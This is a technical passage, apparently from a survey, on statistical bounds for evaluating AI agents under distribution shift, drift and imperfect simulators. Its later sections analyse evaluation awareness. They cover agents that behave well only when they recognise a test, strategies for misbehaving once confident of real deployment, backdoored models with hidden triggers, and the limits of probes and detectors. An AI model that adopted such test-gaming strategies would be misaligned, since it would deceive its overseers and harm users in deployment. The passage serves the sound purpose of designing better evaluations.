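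## Does a bound survive a change in tasks or environment?

The bounds so far leave out shift error, the gap between the agent's expected score in tests (S_test) and in deployment (S_dep). An evaluator can bound this error if she knows how far apart the test and deployment distributions are, or if she has some scored episodes from deployment.

### Total variation and χ²

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose 60% of test tasks but only 45% of deployment tasks involve Python, and no other group of tasks differs by more than 15 points. TV is then 0.15, and replacing 15% of the test tasks would turn the test distribution into the deployment distribution. Each replacement changes a score by at most 1, so

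|S_dep − S_test| ≤ TV.

This assumes that the agent has the same success rate on each task in both settings. If the environment also behaves differently, TV has to compare whole episodes instead of tasks.

For the coding agent that passed 80 of 100 tasks, the Clopper–Pearson interval for S_test was 71% to 87%. With a TV of 0.15, the range for S_dep is 56% to 100%. Even with a million test episodes and the same pass rate, the range would be 65% to 95%.

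The χ² (chi-squared) divergence depends on how much more or less common each task becomes. Let w be a task's probability in deployment divided by its probability in tests, so a task that is twice as common in deployment has w = 2. Then

χ² = E_test[(w − 1)²],

where E_test is the average over the test distribution. Since w − 1 averages zero over that distribution, the change in the expected score is

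S_dep − S_test = E_test[(w − 1)(score − S_test)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. This gives

|S_dep − S_test| ≤ √(χ² · Var_test(score)).

At a success rate of 80%, the variance of a pass/fail score is 0.16, so a χ² of 0.25 allows the success rate to change by up to √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.2, or 20 points, however large n is. For example, suppose the agent always passes 80% of the test tasks and always fails the others. If the tasks it fails are twice as common in deployment and the tasks it passes are a quarter less common, χ² is 0.25 and the success rate falls by the full 20 points, to 60%.

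If the agent's policy is random and only the mix of tasks changes, the evaluator can replace the variance of the score with V_task, the variance in success rate across tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, V_task was about half the total variance, so a χ² of 0.25 allows a change of up to 17 points instead of 24.

The χ² bound is narrow for very reliable agents. At a success rate of 98%, the same χ² allows a change of only 7 points. But the bound is useless if deployment contains tasks that are extremely rare in tests, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. If one kind of task makes up 1% of deployment tasks but only one in a million test tasks, χ² is about 100. At a success rate of 80%, the formula then allows a change of 400 points, while the total variation bound allows about 1 point.

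An evaluator rarely knows either quantity. She can compare simple features of the two sets of tasks, such as the programming language, but this gives only a lower limit on TV because tasks in the same language can also differ. She needs an upper limit. The bounds are more useful for calculating how much shift an agent could tolerate. If its expected score in tests is 80% and the company needs 70%, any shift with a TV of up to 0.1 is acceptable.

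### Importance weighting

If the evaluator knows w for each test task, she can correct the score instead of only bounding the error. She multiplies each task's score by its w and averages the results. This method, called importance weighting, gives the right answer on average because it gives more weight to tasks that are too rare in the test.

Suppose the coding agent passed 72 of 80 Python tasks and 8 of 20 Java tasks, for an observed score of 80% on the 100 tasks. In deployment, half of the tasks are in each language, and within each language they resemble the test tasks. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for Python and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for Java, so the corrected score is (72 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5)/100, or 65%.

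The corrected score is less precise because it relies heavily on 20 Java tasks. The effective sample size measures this loss. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) defines it as

n/(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is 0.5625, so the 100 episodes are about as informative as 64 episodes from deployment. Practitioners often calculate this effective sample size from the weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes that it lies between 1 and n. It is 1 if a single episode has all the weight.

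A finite-sample bound can widen more than one would predict from the effective sample size. The weighted scores now range from 0 to 2.5, so Hoeffding's half-width for 100 episodes grows from 13.6 to 34 points.

The method fails if the distributions barely overlap. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, the required sample size is roughly e^KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln w over deployment. For a changed environment, the evaluator has to weight whole episodes, and the divergences of the individual steps add up. If each of 100 steps contributes 0.1, KL is 10 and she needs about 22,000 episodes.

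No sample size is enough when deployment contains tasks that the tests lack. Suppose 5% of real tasks are in Rust and the test distribution contains none, so there are no Rust scores to weight. If the agent's corrected score on the other 95% is 65%, its overall expected score could be anywhere from 61.75% to 66.75%, even without sampling error. The range would be much wider if half of the real tasks were of an untested kind. An effective sample size calculated from the test episodes does not reveal this problem, because none of those episodes is in Rust.

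### Several environments at once

An agent may have to work for many companies, each with its own mix of tasks. Wu and colleagues study how many episodes an evaluator needs to estimate the agent's expected score in each of K environments to within ε, so that all K estimates are that accurate with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to K/ε². The proof uses K environments, each with a single task that appears in no other environment. A coin toss sets the agent's success rate on each task slightly above or below 50%. Determining whether the rate is above or below 50% takes on the order of 1/ε² runs for each task, and runs of one task provide no information about the others. An evaluator who wants only the lowest of the K scores faces the same difficulty, since any of the environments could be the worst.

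If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw all her tasks from one sampling distribution q and reuse every episode for every environment. For each environment, she weights the scores by its own probabilities divided by those of q. The number of episodes is then of order

(1 + V) · ln(K/δ)/ε².

The χ²-radius V measures how well a single distribution q can cover all the environments. It is the maximum χ² divergence from any environment to q, with q chosen to make that maximum as small as possible.

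Wu and colleagues first prove that the weighted scores have a variance of at most 1 + V. They then divide the episodes into blocks, average the weighted scores in each block, and take the median of these averages. A few weights can be very large, which would make Hoeffding's bound too wide, but a few blocks with extreme weights hardly affect the median. A union bound then covers all K environments.

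Suppose ten companies each take 90% of their tasks from a shared pool and 10% from a pool of their own. The best q draws 74% of the tasks from the shared pool and 2.6% from each company's own pool, which gives a V of about 0.48. Evaluating an agent in all ten environments then takes only about 1.5 times as many episodes as evaluating it in one, ignoring the logarithm and the constants.

The constants can outweigh this advantage. For an error of at most 10 points at 95% confidence, the block method in the proof needs about 15,000 episodes, while separate Hoeffding tests, with 300 episodes for each company, need only 3,000. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the largest weight, would reduce the number of shared episodes to about 1,900. An evaluator should calculate the width for her own case before relying on the better rate.

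Evaluating more environments requires more episodes even when the environments overlap well. Wu and colleagues construct families in which V is at most 1, but every method needs on the order of ln K/ε² episodes. They also extend their method to infinitely many environments. The evaluator chooses a finite list such that every environment is within a total variation distance of ε/2 from one on the list, then uses the listed environment's estimate for both.

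These results assume that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution, which she needs to calculate the weights. A vendor that has seen its customers' past requests might know these distributions approximately, but a vendor preparing for new customers would not.

### Small changes in long episodes

Total variation (TV) can be large even when the physical change is small. If a robot's camera moves by a millimetre, every image may differ slightly from the test images, so TV can be 1 even though the robot behaves almost as before. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the environment, policy and reward are all Lipschitz continuous, as they do in their bound for training.

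Let ζ be the size of the change, and let L be the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the state. As before, ν is the most that one step can multiply a small difference, and γ discounts later rewards. If only the starting state changes, by at most ζ, the expected total reward changes by at most

L·ζ · Σ γᵗνᵗ, summed from t = 0 to T.

The initial difference is at most νᵗζ after t steps. If the transitions change instead, every step adds a new difference of up to ζ, and later steps multiply it. After t steps, the total is at most ζ(1 + ν + … + νᵗ⁻¹), so the bound becomes

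L·ζ · Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1).

This sum also appeared in the bound for training. The table gives the multipliers of L·ζ over 100 steps without discounting (γ = 1).

| What changes | ν = 0.9 | ν = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | about 152,000 |
| Transitions | about 910 | about 1.5 million |

Suppose the evaluator wants the average reward per step to change by at most 0.01. With changed transitions, L·ζ can be about 0.001 at ν = 0.9, but must be less than one in a million at ν = 1.1, which would require an almost perfect simulator.

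Wang and colleagues also measured the effect in a simulation by adding random disturbances of size ζ to the test environment. The table shows the average gap between training and test reward, which they did not scale to lie between 0 and 1.

| Size of disturbance | Changed starting state | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 451 |
| 100 | 0.659 | 8,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.532 | 73,300 |

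Disturbing the transitions had a very large effect, which the researchers attribute to accumulation over the episode. Disturbing the starting state had no clear effect, and the gaps stayed close to the roughly 0.5 measured without a shift. The formulas allow both effects to grow in proportion to ζ, so the bound for starting states was far too loose here.

The smoothness assumption does not suit coding agents, but the evaluator can instead use the total variation distance at each step. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, this distance between the real environment's response and the test environment's is at most 0.001. The evaluator can then pair the two environments so that they give the same response with probability at least 99.9% at each step. Over 100 steps, the probability that they ever differ is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, so the expected score changes by at most about 9.5 points.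 With a distance of 0.01 per step, the limit is about 63 points.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

A change of tasks can affect an agent's safety more than its ability. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. They then compared each agent's actions with its teacher's on training tasks and on new ones.

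In one experiment, a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another allowed for disturbances such as gusts of wind. In another experiment, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters handled customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, whose instructions either included or omitted safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. A third experiment used a simple linear control system. The table gives the imitation errors on training tasks and on new tasks. The units differ between experiments, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

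| Experiment | Safe teacher (training → new) | Unsafe teacher (training → new) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control | 2.2 → 4,018 | 1.4 → 34 |
| Quadcopter, forbidden regions | 0.61 → 145 | 0.33 → 25 |
| Quadcopter, disturbances | 0.71 → 194 | 0.33 → 25 |
| Customer records | 16.5 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 16.9 |

On new customer-record tasks, the error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one. A developer who checked only the training tasks would have seen almost no difference between the two teachers.

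Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour that ignores safety. A small change of destination barely alters the direct route, but it can completely alter the best route around an obstacle. For linear control, they compare how sharply the best controller changes with the task when it must withstand disturbances and when it need not, and they prove a lower bound on the ratio. The bound can be arbitrarily large, but in some cases it is below 1 and so doesn't show that the safe controller changes more sharply. In their simulations, the safe controller consistently did, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

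This theorem does not bound an agent's failure rate on new tasks. The imitation errors are not failure rates, because an agent can depart from its teacher without causing harm. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, so agents that learn safety by trial and error might behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason to measure safety directly on new tasks, even when a high success rate has carried over to them.

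### Drift and updates

The deployment distribution can also change over time, as users find new uses for an agent. An evaluator who keeps scoring real episodes must decide how many days of scores to average. Suppose she scores 20 randomly chosen episodes a day and knows that the agent's expected score changes by at most 0.1 points a day. Averaging over more days reduces the sampling error but includes older scores, which may not reflect the agent's current expected score as closely.

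| Period | Hoeffding half-width | Allowance for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11.5 points | 0.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 45 days | 4.5 points | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
| 365 days | 1.6 points | 18.3 points | 19.8 points |

The best period is about 45 days. Including older episodes would widen the bound, and she could not choose the period without a limit on the drift.

An update to the agent can cause a sudden change. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) forecast the scores of 50 agents and put intervals around the forecasts using conformal prediction, which sets the width from past forecast errors. With 99 past errors, for example, the margin for an 80% interval is the 80th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it falls within the margin with probability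 at least 80%.

This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the errors is equally likely. A new release violates it because the old version's errors don't represent the new version's errors. Gao and colleagues therefore also used adaptive conformal inference, which widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a success. For 80% coverage, the adjustment after a miss is four times as large as the one after a success, so the adjustments balance when one forecast in five misses.

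The ordinary 80% intervals contained the score 81% of the time for forecasts 24 hours ahead and 79% of the time at 72 hours. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to about their earlier width over 48 hours. The non-adaptive intervals stayed the same width and contained the score less often.

The results for individual agents are less clear. In one place, the paper reports average coverage of 80.4% across all 50 agents, with five below 75%. In another, it reports average coverage of 64.6% for the 15 most volatile agents, with 11 below 75%. These results can't describe the same intervals, because 11 agents can't be below 75% if only five of all 50 are. Using separate past errors for volatile agents raised their coverage to 80.4% but made the intervals 22% wider.

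The forecasts also predict a composite score, of which benchmark results make up only 35%. The rest comes from adoption, online sentiment and development activity. The adaptive guarantee is for long-run coverage, and Gao and colleagues state it only for bounded shifts. Coverage could therefore fail in the first hours after a release, when users know least about the new version. The guarantee also requires a steady supply of new scores.

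Conformal prediction is harder to apply to the steps within an episode. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each step depends on earlier ones and that an agent's decisions change the situations it meets later. Treating each episode as one observation avoids this problem but leaves far fewer observations.

### Combining test and deployment data

Any guarantee about an agent's performance in deployment requires either a limit on how much deployment differs from the tests or data from deployment. Suppose 30% of deployment tasks are of a kind missing from the tests. Two agents behave identically on all other tasks, but one passes every task of the missing kind and the other fails every one. Their expected scores in deployment differ by 30 points, and no calculation from test results can tell them apart.

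An evaluator can use unscored deployment data to see which tasks have become more common and adjust their weights, but she still doesn't know how the agent performs on new kinds of task. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance after a shift without scores from deployment give up statistical guarantees. Shift detectors can indicate that performance may have changed, but not by how much.

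The simplest solution is to score a random sample of real episodes and apply an ordinary bound. Sixty episodes give a Hoeffding half-width of 17.5 points for S_dep, with no assumption about the test distribution. If real episodes are expensive, the evaluator can combine them with cheaper test episodes using prediction-powered inference.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this method to robots:

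1. They draw situations from the distribution in which the robot will work.
2. They run the robot in n of these situations and recreate each one in a simulator.
3. They simulate N further situations without a real trial.
4. They average the simulated scores and add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the n pairs.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ simulated score + (1/n) Σ (real score − simulated score).

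Suppose the simulated scores average 70%. In the pairs, the robot averages 62% in reality and 72% in simulation. The simulated scores in the pairs are 10 points too high, so the estimate is 70% minus 10 points, or 60%. This estimate has no systematic error even if the simulator is poor, because it subtracts the simulator's bias as measured in the pairs.

If the two sets are independent, the variance of the estimate is

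Var(simulated)/N + Var(real − simulated)/n.

More simulations reduce only the first term, so the method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot policy, trained to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They repeatedly selected 60 of these objects for paired trials. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the average 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points and reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. There was no reduction when the correlation was about zero.

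The intervals come from a betting method, so their guarantee holds at the actual number of trials, but it still requires random draws from the robot's working environment. The experiment only approximated this, since the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. It also used a collection of 120 objects to represent everything the robot might have to pick up.

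Simulators can be badly wrong about the level of performance. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy succeeded at stacking dishes 100% of the time in reality but 34% in simulation, a shift error of 66 points. The correlation between real and simulated success rates on that task was 0.88, but it came from only three policies, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 30% of the time. The simulator in *DreamFAR* (2026) tended to be too optimistic instead. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.71 with real ones over six combinations of policy and task. Correlations between averages may help an evaluator rank policies, but prediction-powered inference depends on the correlation between real and simulated results on individual episodes.

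For a software agent, an automatic grader can replace the simulator. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes using a language model to grade many outputs while people check a small sample. Suppose a model grades 5,000 real episodes and passes 85% of them. In a random sample of 200, it passes 84% and human reviewers pass 73%. Subtracting this 11-point gap from 85% gives a corrected success rate of 74%. If the model and the reviewers disagree on 15% of the sample, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the human grades alone. The improvement is small because the model makes many mistakes.

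*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that the usual intervals rely on the normal approximation, which is less accurate for small samples. A refinement called PPI++ gives the automatic grades less weight when they are poor predictors. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* explains that this keeps inaccurate grades from increasing the variance.

After an update, the available deployment records come from the old version of the agent. An evaluator can weight each recorded episode by the new version's probability of taking the same actions, divided by the old version's. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this weight multiplies across steps. If the new version is 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is about 131, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. *PERRY* adds synthetic episodes from a model of the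 environment and uses the real records to correct their bias. It proves that the resulting intervals reach the intended coverage either in large samples or to within a small margin in finite ones. It tests the method on inventory control, robotics and medical treatment, which have far fewer possible actions than a language-model agent. For such an agent, it may be more practical to run the new version on a small random share of real tasks and score those episodes directly.

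## What does a bound say about an agent that can recognise a test?

Suppose a coding agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise deletes files unrelated to its task. If it recognises every test, an evaluator can run 30,000 episodes without a failure and get a 95% upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate. This limit is correct for the test distribution, where the agent never fails, but it does not apply to the deployment distribution, where the agent could fail in every use.

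This is a form of shift error, but the tasks can be identical in both settings. A detail unrelated to the task, such as a folder in which every file has the same date, can determine whether the agent fails. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an agent's ability to recognise a test. OpenAI reports that this ability has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

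### Recognising a test and acting on it

An agent can recognise a test and still behave as it would in deployment. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), experiments suggest that three things vary partly independently: whether an agent detects a test, whether it changes its behaviour because of the test, and whether it has an internal representation of the test that researchers can manipulate. An evaluator who has measured one therefore can't assume the others.

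The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also distinguishes two reasons an agent might suspect a test. The task may have such high stakes that companies probably don't yet give it to AI systems, or the environment may look artificial. Suspicion about the task need not bias the score, because the same request from a real user would be just as suspicious, and the agent would probably act the same way. An artificial environment is a bigger problem because the agent won't encounter it in deployment.

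Acting on a test cue can be harmless. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a language model trained to write type hints, which are optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program, during evaluation but not in deployment. A test of this model would still give a precise but misleading estimate of how often users will see type hints.

An agent that cannot recognise a test can also fail only in deployment, if it meets conditions there that the tests hardly covered. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. The car may fail when a buyer drives it in a snowy region.

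*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares innocent and deliberate failures in a toy example. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. Another can find its way in either case but wants to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

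Both agents can pass all 1,000 tests, which gives each an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. Yet both could fail in up to half of the deployment layouts. Adding test layouts that have no guardrails would reveal the failures of both agents. The difference between the agents matters after that change, because an agent that deliberately behaves differently in tests could look for another cue.

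Santos-Grueiro proves that no behavioural test can distinguish two agents that act alike in every situation it covers, whatever they do elsewhere. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) considers an evaluator checking whether someone has tampered with a system. If the clean and tampered systems respond identically on the test distribution, every method flags both equally often, however good the grader and however many tests she runs. If their responses differ by an average total variation distance of 0.0001 per test, then 1,000 tests can make her at most 10 percentage points more likely to flag the tampered system than the clean one.

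### When tests and deployment look alike

An evaluator can guarantee something about deployment if the agent observes little difference between tests and deployment. Let τ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the agent's observations over a whole episode in tests and in deployment. These observations include the instruction, the files and every response to the agent's actions.

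The total variation bound for a change of tasks also applies to these observations. The agent has nothing else to go on, so whenever it observes the same things in both settings, it acts in the same way and gets the same score on average. Therefore

|S_dep − S_test| ≤ τ.

The bound requires no assumption about the agent's motives or intelligence, but the scoring rule must be the same in both settings. The value of τ can differ between agents. An agent that only edits files may see no difference between a test machine and a real one, while another checks the network connection and finds that the test machine is offline.

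After 30,000 clean episodes, a τ of 0.01 would give a bound of 1.01% on the failure rate in deployment, of which τ contributes 1 percentage point. Lowering the bound to 0.02% would require a τ of at most 0.0001, which seems out of reach for any realistic simulation of a software company.

Small clues add up over a long episode. Suppose a detail appears in 60% of a test environment's responses and 40% of a real one's, independently each time. A single response gives a τ of 0.2. After 25 responses, an agent that guesses "test" if the detail appeared in most of them, and "real" otherwise, is right about 85% of the time in either setting, and τ is 0.69.

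Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a related limit from the mutual information I, which measures how much an agent's observations reveal on average about whether it is in a test. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss changes by at most

√(2I).

An I of 0.02 allows a change of up to 20 points. For comparison, I is about 0.69 when tests and deployment are equally likely and the agent can always tell them apart.

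The theorem needs two conditions that its statement leaves out. First, the loss function has to be the same in tests and deployment. If deleting a file counts as harmless in tests and harmful in deployment, the expected losses differ even for an agent that can't tell the two settings apart. Second, tests and deployment have to be equally likely in the calculation of I. If tests make up only 1% of all episodes and the agent recognises every one, I is 0.056 and the formula allows a change of 33 points, but the agent could behave perfectly in every test and fail in every real use. Santos-Grueiro does state this second condition in the paper with the lava example.

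### What a detector can prove

An evaluator can estimate how distinguishable her tests are by training a detector, a program that labels each transcript as a test or as deployment. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its accuracy on test transcripts and its accuracy on deployment transcripts. As Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, explain, the distance is then at least

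2a − 1.

Suppose a detector correctly labels 90% of test transcripts and 80% of deployment transcripts. It then applies the label "test" to 90% of test transcripts and 20% of deployment transcripts, a difference of 70 percentage points. Total variation τ is the largest such difference over all events, so τ is at least 0.7.

The measured accuracy has its own sampling error. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) derives a finite-sample lower limit for a detector tested on transcripts it was not trained on. With 200 transcripts of each kind and a measured accuracy of 85%, Hoeffding's bound puts the true accuracy above 78.9% at 95% confidence, so τ is at least 0.58.

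Many researchers instead report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher suspicion score than a random deployment transcript. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the best possible AUROC is 1/2 + τ − τ²/2. Solving for τ gives

τ ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

An AUROC of 0.9 therefore shows that τ is at least 0.55.

A detector that can tell tests from deployment proves that they differ, but failing to do so may only mean that the detector is poor. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the estimate of τ falls short by twice the difference between the detector's error rate and the lowest possible one. If the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of 90%, τ is 0.8. A detector with 60% accuracy would show only that τ is at least 0.2, and an agent with more knowledge of software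 might come much closer to 0.8.

The choice of cutoff matters too. In a simulation by Michel and Näf, 99% of the second sample came from the same distribution as the first, and 1% came from a very different one. They trained a detector to estimate the probability that a point belongs to the second sample. With the usual cutoff of 50%, it did no better than chance on 10,000 points from each sample. With a cutoff of 70%, it flagged 75 points from the second sample and only 13 from the first, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. They also constructed a lower limit that remains valid in large samples when the evaluator uses the data to choose the cutoff.

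*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives an estimator for comparing how common each category of task is in tests and in deployment. This comparison also yields only a lower limit on τ.

An upper limit on τ has to come from knowing how the evaluator built the tests. If she scores a random sample of real episodes after they have ended, τ is zero. Building tests to resemble production is less certain, but it can help considerably. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the rate of signs of evaluation awareness in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, whereas in traditional alignment evaluations it was roughly 100 to 1,000 times the production rate.

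### Recognising deployment

A strategic agent doesn't need to recognise tests if it can sometimes recognise deployment. The forum post *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a strategy in which the agent behaves as intended by default and deviates only when it is confident that the situation is real and the action matters. Such an agent passes every test, including the ones it doesn't recognise.

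Another version of the essay, *Deployment Awareness*, compares this with an agent that recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it sees no sign of one. That agent has almost no chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure, because it will fail to recognise about ten of them. An agent that misbehaves only when it is certain a situation is real, and is certain in 1% of real situations, gets through all 1,000 tests and has 10,000 opportunities to misbehave in a million uses.

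The bound with τ still holds here. If 1% of deployment episodes contain something that never occurs in tests, τ is at least 0.01, which is enough to allow those 10,000 failures. But the evaluator would have trouble noticing the difference. If nothing else differs, even the best detector has a balanced accuracy of only 50.5%, and she would need about 60,000 transcripts to distinguish this from chance using Hoeffding's bound. She would need far fewer with a cutoff that picks out the most suspicious transcripts, as in Michel and Näf's simulation.

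*Deployment Awareness* adds that an agent could cheat even if it couldn't tell testing from deployment. An agent that misbehaves at random once in 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but it will cause hundreds of failures a day if it is used millions of times daily. The zero-failure bound already covers such random misbehaviour, but no number of test episodes covers behaviour that depends on recognising deployment.

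Both strategies require the agent to anticipate that deployment will follow the tests. *Deployment Awareness* suggests that training might also produce cautious behaviour without such reasoning, if developers repeatedly discard agents whose misbehaviour they can detect. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluation design needs to account for agents that understand their circumstances, and that game theory can help.

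### A lower bound on the evaluator's error

Srivastava calculates how badly an evaluator can misjudge deployment when a dangerous condition is rare in tests. The condition could be snow, or the agent's conclusion that it is not in a test. The condition occurs in a share q_test of test episodes and q_dep of deployment episodes. A safe model has the same expected loss whether or not the condition holds. An unsafe model gives the same outputs except under the condition, where its expected loss differs by L.

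The argument has four steps:

1. In one test episode, the two models can respond differently only if the condition holds, which happens with probability q_test.
2. In n independent episodes, the condition never occurs with probability (1 − q_test)ⁿ. The evaluator then sees the same record from either model.
3. In deployment, the two models' expected losses differ by q_dep·L.
4. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the evaluator receives. When the records are the same, her estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two expected losses half the time, and is then off by at least half their difference.

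Multiplying these factors gives an average error of at least

(q_dep·L/4)(1 − q_test)ⁿ

for at least one of the two models. With q_dep = 0.5, L = 1, q_test = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

The factor 1/4 is valid but can be raised to 1/2. For any estimate, the distances to the two possible expected losses add up to at least q_dep·L, so their average is at least half of that. With the factor 1/2, the minimum error in the example rises to about 23 points. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported an expected loss of 25% would be off by 25 points, so the 1,000 tests can reduce her error by at most about 2 points. The table gives the minimum error in percentage points with the factor 1/2, for q_dep = 0.5 and L = 1.

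| q_test | 1,000 episodes | 30,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 22.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 9.2 | less than 0.1 |

If the condition is only rare, the evaluator can reduce her error by running more episodes. At a q_test of 0.001, Srivastava's formula gives 2,996 episodes for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. (The exact minimum is 2,995, because the formula is slightly approximate.) The calculation is the same as for a clean test record. If the agent recognises every test, q_test is zero and more episodes don't lower the minimum error.

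Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each query based on earlier answers. He hides the condition among the possible inputs so that every new query has the same probability, q_test, of meeting it. The minimum error is then (q_test·L/4)(1 − n·q_test). For any q_test, this is at most L/(16n), or less than 0.01 percentage points for 1,000 queries and L = 1, so it is no practical obstacle. The bound is small because, as Srivastava acknowledges, the hidden condition is on average as rare in deployment as in testing.

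He uses cryptography to make the condition common in deployment but undiscoverable in tests. Under standard but unproven assumptions, a model can have a dangerous condition that always holds in deployment but that an evaluator with realistic computing power has practically no chance of triggering through queries.

### What the lower bound leaves out

These are worst-case results. Srivastava constructs models for which black-box testing fails, and notes that this doesn't imply that typical trained models behave this way. An evaluator who knows how the developer trained an agent may have good reason to think such behaviour unlikely, but that reason won't come from the test record.

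The result depends mostly on the assumption that the black-box evaluator also has no data from deployment. With a q_dep of 0.5, ten random deployment episodes would miss the condition only about once in 1,000 times. The evaluator would need more than 69,000 test episodes for the same assurance at a q_test of 0.0001. But any harm in a deployment episode has already happened by the time it is scored, which may be acceptable for a faulty repair but not for an attack on a power grid.

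### Looking inside the model

Srivastava proposes using a probe to avoid the problem. The probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags episodes in which the dangerous condition seems to hold. The evaluator uses it to estimate how often the condition occurs in deployment, and how large the loss is when the condition holds and when it does not. The evaluator then combines these numbers into an estimate of the expected loss.

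The estimate of how often the condition occurs is sound. Suppose the condition holds in 10% of deployment episodes, and the probe flags 90% of the episodes with it and 10% of those without it. The probe then flags 18% of all episodes. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 10% and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct 10%.

The correction for the losses is wrong. Let ℓ₁ be the expected loss under the condition and ℓ₀ the expected loss otherwise. Half of the flagged episodes are false alarms, so their average loss is 0.5ℓ₁ + 0.5ℓ₀. Among the unflagged episodes, the average is about 0.012ℓ₁ + 0.988ℓ₀. Srivastava's estimate of ℓ₁ is

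(0.9 × flagged average − 0.1 × unflagged average)/0.8,

which has an expected value of about 0.56ℓ₁ + 0.44ℓ₀ instead of ℓ₁.

If the model always fails under the condition and never otherwise, the true failure rate in deployment is 10%. The proposed method would estimate about 1.2%, however many episodes the evaluator collected, because the formula uses the share of dangerous episodes that the probe flags instead of the share of flagged episodes that are dangerous. The mistake is hard to see in the proof, which changes the weights of the two averages and then drops a factor. An evaluator who knows the probe's accuracy can correct the formula by solving for ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ with the right shares.

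Even after this repair, Srivastava's theorem takes the losses from test episodes, where the condition is rare, and the number of episodes it requires doesn't depend on q_test. For an error of 10 points at 95% confidence with this probe, it requires about 15,400 test episodes. If q_test is 0.0001, only one or two of those would contain the condition, among about 1,540 false alarms. The evaluator can't estimate ℓ₁ from one or two episodes. A probe can still be useful for measuring how often the condition occurs in deployment, provided that it remains as accurate there as it was during calibration.

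A developer could also try to remove the information that an agent would need to recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro trained a probe to identify a model's setting from its last layer, while training the model to defeat the probe. He tested this on models with planted faults, such as writing insecure code only when a time cue appears. The training suppressed the faults without measurable loss of usefulness, but its effect on the probe varied. When the fault was agreeing with a user's false scientific claims, the fault and the probe's success disappeared together in some models. The insecure code disappeared even though the probe could still tell the settings apart. In some repetitions with another model family, a fault came back as the training pressure increased.

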